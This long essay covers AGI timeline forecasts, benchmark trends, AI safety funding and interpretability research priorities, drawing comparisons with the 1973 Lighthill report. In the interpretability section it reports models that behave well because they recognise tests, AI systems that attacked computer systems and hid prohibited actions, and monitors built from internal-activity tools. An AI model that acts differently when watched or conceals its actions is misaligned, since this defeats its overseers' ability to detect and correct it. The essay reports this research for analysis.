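Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner. In October 2026, he put it two to three years away, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His estimates have shortened. According to a 澎湃新闻 report, *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and two months later that it was three to five years away.

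Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, uses a lower threshold. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent and gave a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

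*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September that AGI had already arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

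| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
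| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | A system does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose its AI researchers over its human ones | 2027 |

Part of the gap between Legg and the survey respondents therefore exists because they are forecasting different things. Machines could do office work for many years before any could wire a house more cheaply than an electrician. Hassabis and the expert panel are forecasting more similar things, and their forecasts differ by about two decades.

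Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change even if the technology improves quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of products that use those methods and from the adoption of those products. Factory owners needed decades to benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They do not think reaching AGI would transform the economy at once, so a reader could accept Hassabis's date and still agree with much of the essay.

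The economic figures so far support the pessimists, but adoption has been faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July.

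Yann LeCun, whose neural network read American cheques in the 1990s, thinks large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly from text and lack a model of the physical world to plan with. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds systems with such models. He disagrees with Hassabis more about method than about dates, since LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade.

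The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been a more general critic. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed over the next 15 months, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Unlike most pessimists, Marcus has also agreed to a specific test. He and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus pointed to that list when Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

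### Four mistakes and their mirror images

Lighthill often judged a goal by the method people were using to pursue it. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a similar argument about AGI. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that another equally large scale-up of reinforcement learning would take five times as much electricity as the world now generates in a year, and puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2032 at well under 1%. Even if the calculation is right, it limits only one way of improving a model. Lighthill was right that no computer could search every line of play in chess, but programmers found other ways to improve their programs.

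Optimists can make the reverse mistake, judging a whole job by one task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them at reading scans within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

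A run of disappointing results can look like a trend, as the results in computer chess did to Lighthill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark on which the best language models improved from 0 per cent in 2020 to only 5 per cent in 2024. Many people expected further progress to take years, but a new OpenAI model scored about 76 per cent in December 2024.

The opposite mistake is to treat a burst of progress as permanent. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of Lifland's colleagues, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI researchers would surpass human ones before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected it in 2027, largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group may be right, but it moved its date by more than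 a year largely because of an uncertain estimate.

Many of Lighthill's pessimistic claims had no date, and people who call language models a dead end today seldom say when the failure should be obvious. No amount of progress short of AGI can disprove such a claim. Optimists more often give a date without saying what is supposed to happen then. If Huang does not say what he means by AGI, nobody can later show that it had not arrived in September 2026.

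People also change the test once a program has passed it. Under Lighthill's categories this happened automatically, because a robot that became useful no longer counted as a robot. Optimists can also choose a convenient test. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted Huang's remark, scored 62.7 per cent on the latest version of ARC-AGI under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so optimists and sceptics can each quote the figure that suits them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

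Changing a test can be reasonable. People thought that champion-level chess required general intelligence until Deep Blue won without it, and after that it made no sense to keep using chess as the test. But critics are more believable if they explain beforehand what passing a test would show, as Marcus and Brundage did.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark of hard questions written by specialists in many subjects, with short answers that a computer could check. The best model at the time scored 8 per cent on the full set. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent in September 2026, according to AGI Society, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent two months later, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

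The starting score made AI look weaker than it was, because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. The final score makes it look slightly stronger, because Fable could use tools and the models of early 2025 had worked without them. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, so the high scores do not depend on badly written questions.

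Even with these corrections, a forecaster could easily have underestimated progress, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. The odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, are a more useful measure. They rose from 0.087 at a score of 8 per cent to 2.88 at 74.2 per cent, about a 33-fold increase. That is five doublings in 22 months, or one every four to five months. If the odds doubled steadily, the scores would be 8, 15, 26, 41, 58 and 74 per cent. Someone who saw the first step and added seven points each time would expect a final score of only 43 per cent. Real scores were less regular, and Astra's and Fable's were only two months apart. But Todd says he made the same mistake in early 2025, when he took a rise from 2 to 4 per cent to be much smaller than one from 10 to 20.

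The score of 74.2 per cent shows that anyone who took the 8 per cent as a sign that language models had reached their limit was wrong, as was anyone who thought they could not answer specialist questions across many subjects. It does not show that Fable can choose a research problem, run an experiment for six months or notice that a field is asking the wrong question. Phan and colleagues wrote at the start that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI, so a sceptic who repeats this now is not changing the standard.

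### Insiders and outsiders

Lighthill, an outsider, forecast the date of general AI better than the insiders who wrote to him. Recent evidence favours insiders, though not consistently. In the tournament, domain experts gave the actual outcomes of the four AI questions an average probability of 24.6 per cent, while superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites earlier forecasting contests in which AI experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did.

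Todd's scoring suggests that some insiders forecast AI progress better than others. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, academic and other experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies came closest, though they expected progress to be slightly too fast. He suggests reading a company head's "six months" as six to 18 months. Company heads see models before the public does and know how much computing power they are about to buy, but they also gain from exciting investors, and some have been badly wrong.

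AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Besides Hinton's, the failed predictions were Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The site picks the most prominent forecasts, which are likely to be the rashest, so insiders may be right more often than one time in five.

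Superforecasters have been catching up with the experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the expert panel raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts did, and their median date for AGI, 2047, is now slightly earlier than the experts'. But this shift can be overstated. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the Institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about when AI will beat its forecasting test, though Good Judgment organises the superforecasters and so has an interest in how people see them.

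In the tournament, a formula that continued the current trend did better than the typical individual from either group, and even the combined forecast of all the participants did not clearly beat it. A Council member in 1973 could not have used such a formula, because AI had few standard tests whose past scores could be projected forward. Today a funder can compare an eminent pessimist's forecast with the trend and ask why the trend should not continue.

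A forecaster's record on benchmarks is most useful for judging their predictions about the next year or two. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no connection with their views on long-term risks, so a good record is not much reason to trust someone's date for AGI. One of the next tournament questions to close, in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and domain experts 9 per cent.

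## Funding for AI safety research and where the comparison holds

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit the harm when they do not. Its value depends partly on what those systems will soon be able to do, so anyone who funds it is acting on a forecast of AI capabilities. Expert forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities differ by decades. A fairly small number of people decide how to spend the money despite this disagreement, and some of their decisions resemble the one the SRC faced in 1973.

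### Who pays

AI companies probably spend the most on AI safety research, through their own safety teams, but they seldom publish what those teams cost. Philanthropic funding is easier to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists the main donors, though many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
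|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million | 6 |

The total rises from about $540 million to about $1.8 billion in a year, and 107 people handle it. These sums are slightly too high because some funders give to one another, and they include money for policy work and training as well as research.

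Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for more than half of the 2026 funding. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One of the smaller funders, Lightcone Commons, started in 2026 with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz. So there are fewer independent donors than funders on the list.

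Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models.

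AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. AISI therefore funds research jointly with companies whose models it tests.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in partnership with Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor to AI safety research.

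### Who steers

Flowers steered Lighthill in private letters that historians read decades later, whereas British ministers now do much of their steering in public. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July that year he proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, shift towards national security, defence and sovereign capability. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether this would reduce the institute's other AI research, the government answered that the reforms would build on existing strengths (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

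Researchers can object to a public letter, which Edinburgh's researchers could not do in 1971. But an institute that depends on government money will find it hard to refuse the minister's request, even a public one. AISI is also moving closer to the centre of power, as it will join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

Private funders direct research differently from the SRC, which mostly waited for scientists to apply. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written in May 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member explains that the organisation increasingly identifies a gap itself, recruits someone to found a project that fills it, and helps the project grow. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to make room for this work. Such a funder does not need an outside reviewer to tell it which research matters, because its own staff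 decide before any researcher applies.

Their reasons are mostly private. When a commenter named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, the Coefficient employee declined to discuss particular groups, but said he knew things about some Survival and Flourishing Fund grantees that made him pessimistic about them. Such discretion is normal and often kind, and the SRC had similar grounds for withholding Lighthill's pages on individuals. But Lighthill published his general argument alongside Sutherland's reply, while a safety researcher whom Coefficient turns down may be given no argument to answer.

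### Interpretability as a modern category B

*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a neural network to try to explain how it reaches its answers. Developers design the training, but nobody writes the billions of numbers it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, a question similar to the one Lighthill had about robots.

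The most ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer a network and explain completely how it works. That goal is in roughly the same position as category B was, because it is not a product and the science behind it is young. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the approach rests on a belief that networks have a description people can understand. Nobody has yet produced such a description of a large model.

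One obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent several concepts, which they called *superposition*. They tried to separate the concepts with a second model, a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents the network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept.

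Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders got better at reproducing the model's original activity, but the team could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. The team had also expected detectors built from the autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and would choose problems where it could measure success.

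Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers under Jack Lindsey found a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

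Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had moved from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, whereas translating internal activity into text was proving workable. It also had more urgent work to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder tasks than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide prohibited actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

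*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal activity into text. The method uses two copies of the model. One receives a snapshot of the original's activity and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

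However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a copy could write something plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He thinks most practical methods are like looking for a fault in a program by printing out a few values at a time, instead of using a debugger that shows what the program is doing at each step. The methods give little information at once, and a researcher can easily misread it. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without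 warning.

Gao also reports progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models to be simple inside, which is easier than explaining an existing one. Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise.

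One reader replied that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model, and that being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that made it wrong. Christopher Potts of Stanford rejects this kind of pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part, and that biologists have not given up. The comparison supports trying, but after centuries of work biologists still cannot fully explain a whole organism.

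Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons because they misread the early evidence. In 2023, an Anthropic study rated the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for how well people could interpret it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses he audited in a newer, much larger model have one main function. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in an older image network to flaws in its design and to weak tools. When he retrained that network with ordinary improvements, nearly all the neurons in its last layer made sense.

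If Cammarata is right, many of his colleagues made Lighthill's mistake of judging a goal by the tools of the day. But his essay is a working hypothesis. The 90 per cent figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job, and knowing what a neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of them produce a decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution, because it shows that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, which have learned nothing to explain.

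Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious research by its results on practical tasks, which is close to how Lighthill judged category B. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such a test favours whatever beats simpler methods this year, even if it explains nothing. The danger is real, but the DeepMind team avoided one of Lighthill's errors. It said that one more researcher would probably achieve more on practical problems, without saying that ambitious research should stop. Anthropic's team also still does basic research on how models think and how they apply lessons to new situations.

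The teams also made these decisions themselves. Lighthill had never used the tools he judged, while Lindsey and his colleagues had spent years building theirs. They know far more than he did, but they work for a company that needs answers about its own products soon.

Each team's choice is reasonable, but two leading laboratories have made it within about a year, which leaves fewer places for slow research. The SRC's decision in 1973 covered nearly all of British AI, whereas today researchers at OpenAI, universities and companies such as Goodfire can continue the ambitious line of research. The Alignment Project has supported other long-range work, including a Stanford project on training methods with more predictable results.

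### Too much money or too little

Some critics think this funding is based on speculation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023, with two colleagues, that talk of imagined future catastrophes distracts from the harm AI companies already do, for example by exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, do not oppose spending on safety, but they think researchers focus too much on what models could do and too little on how criminals and companies actually use them.

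As an example of present harm, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's checks on models before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach, but did not ask for less research. The case shows that a laboratory can understand a model's dangers while nobody has the power to act on them.

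It is harder to show that safety funding takes money from work on present harms. As far as outsiders can tell, Moskovitz and Tuna were not choosing between interpretability and a campaign for warehouse workers. Coefficient Giving also funds work on nearer problems. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for projects on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is 1 to 3 per cent of what it expects to give for AI in the year, so critics could also cite the offer as evidence that its priorities are wrong.

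Displacement is more plausible for attention and trained people. A good computer scientist who studies loss of control is not studying biased hiring software. But much of AISI's official list, such as fraud and child abuse images, concerns crimes already happening, and Lindsey's investigations also cover recent incidents. The division between present and future harms is less clear than it was in 2023.

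Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament in March 2026, as background to the Alignment Project, that many experts take the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that people might succeed in understanding AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful, and that they should hurry to do so. However sincere he is, his company is helping to set the pace of AI development, so the question of why he does not slow down remains.

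Funding for AI safety research looks small beside the industry's spending. The journalist Tom Quinn asked whether Britain's alignment programme could keep up with the industry's growth, and in a Lords debate the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading global companies' spending this year at about £500 billion. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about £1 for every £18,500 of that. The ratio is a poor guide to how much would be enough, since most of the companies' money presumably goes on chips and buildings, and safety researchers cannot use a thousand times more money well.

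A shortage of grantmakers already limits how much money is spent. The Coefficient employee expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year and wrote that the organisation often hired fewer people than planned. This puzzled the commenter who had named five organisations. He had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recruits study the field for a month or two and then give away millions. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it does harm, the fund should stop.

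The reply was that some groups want money from other donors to avoid relying on one, others fall below Coefficient's standard, and many are waiting for someone to evaluate them. Sutherland had also worried about a shortage of people in 1972, though he meant researchers, not grantmakers.

### Where the comparison breaks

Lighthill's report gave the SRC reason to expect little from AI and therefore to spend little on it. People who expect little from AI today also have less reason to fund safety research, because they see less to guard against. The consequences of being too pessimistic differ, however. If the SRC was too pessimistic, Britain lost industries and scientists, whereas a safety funder who makes the same mistake may leave people unprotected against systems that arrive sooner than expected.

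Pessimism about AI progress also changes which safety research looks worthwhile. Suppose a ten-year programme to understand networks fully has a 20 per cent chance of success. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that dangerous systems will arrive first should give the programme an 8 per cent chance of helping (0.2 × 0.4). Someone who puts early arrival at 10 per cent should give it an 18 per cent chance. People who expect slower progress therefore have more reason to support long-term basic research over monitors that work next year. Google DeepMind's team partly follows this reasoning. It takes seriously the possibility of AGI within two to five years and wants its work to pay off within about ten, but it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

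With private funding, no single official can end safety research as the SRC could end Freddy. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and company safety teams depend on their employers' income. If AI's commercial prospects collapsed, several of these budgets would shrink at the same time. The cuts might do little harm if the technology had stalled, but investors can lose confidence while the systems keep improving.

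British AI recovered after 1983, though it had lost people and time, because researchers could still return to the subject. Safety research may have a deadline. If a company deploys a system that nobody can control, researchers trained three years later will be too late to help. How firm the deadline is depends on forecasts that nobody can yet check, and on whether AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. One of Gao's readers allows for this when he calls an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". AI might shorten the ten years considerably, but people would then have to trust the systems they were trying to make trustworthy.

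### Better ways to judge

Sutherland asked for a panel drawn from several subjects, and the Alignment Project has built something similar. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve these before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, as AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains. Economists and mathematicians won grants as well as computer scientists. This is a much better process than asking one eminent person to read for two months, but the grants are too recent for anyone to know whether it picked the right projects. ALPAC also had knowledgeable members, and funders still ignored the half of its advice that called for more research.

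Forecasts with dates are easier to test. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for breaking through its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic said it was moderately confident of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October.

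Lighthill gave nobody such a clear way to prove him wrong. Anthropic's method would be stronger if the forecast gave a numerical probability and an outsider such as AISI judged the result. "Moderate confidence" could mean 50 or 80 per cent, so no one can score the forecast. Anthropic also judged the result itself. In 2025 Amodei set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal will be harder to settle, because people will disagree about what "most" and "reliably" mean.

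In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. Interpretability researchers already do something similar. One group trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover it. The first group knows the answer, so neither side can argue afterwards about what the method found. A funder could ask supporters of ambitious and practical methods to compete on the same hidden goals, and to agree beforehand what each result would show. The two camps are on good enough terms to do this. Gao thanked both Lindsey and Neel Nanda, a leading member of the DeepMind team, for comments on drafts of his essay. The test would still favour methods that work on current models, whereas Gao is mainly concerned with future ones.

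Staged grants let a funder start cheaply and continue if the results are good. Coefficient Giving typically funds AI governance work for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year, according to *Request for Proposals*, and tries to expand its best grantees quickly. Short grants suit projects that show results quickly, but a PhD takes longer than two years, and Sutherland had wanted support to last five to seven years.

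Funding in stages also works only if the next stage arrives. When AISI announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. AISI was about to receive a large funding increase, so this was not a general cut. But a researcher who had kept a team together for the summer round would have had to find other money, and the studies of funding cuts suggest that people caught between grants suffer most.

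Several funders are the best protection against one mistaken judgement, provided that they judge independently. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 60 per cent of good but unusual projects. With one funder, all of those rejected projects get nothing. With three independent funders, only about 22 per cent of the good but unusual projects get nothing (0.6³), but if two of the funders copy the first, the figure returns to 60 per cent. This is a drawback of a sensible suggestion in the discussion of Coefficient's hiring, that it share its opinions of applicants with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sharing facts, such as whether a group has just received a large grant, would avoid waste, but sharing verdicts would make several funders more like a single one, such as the SRC.
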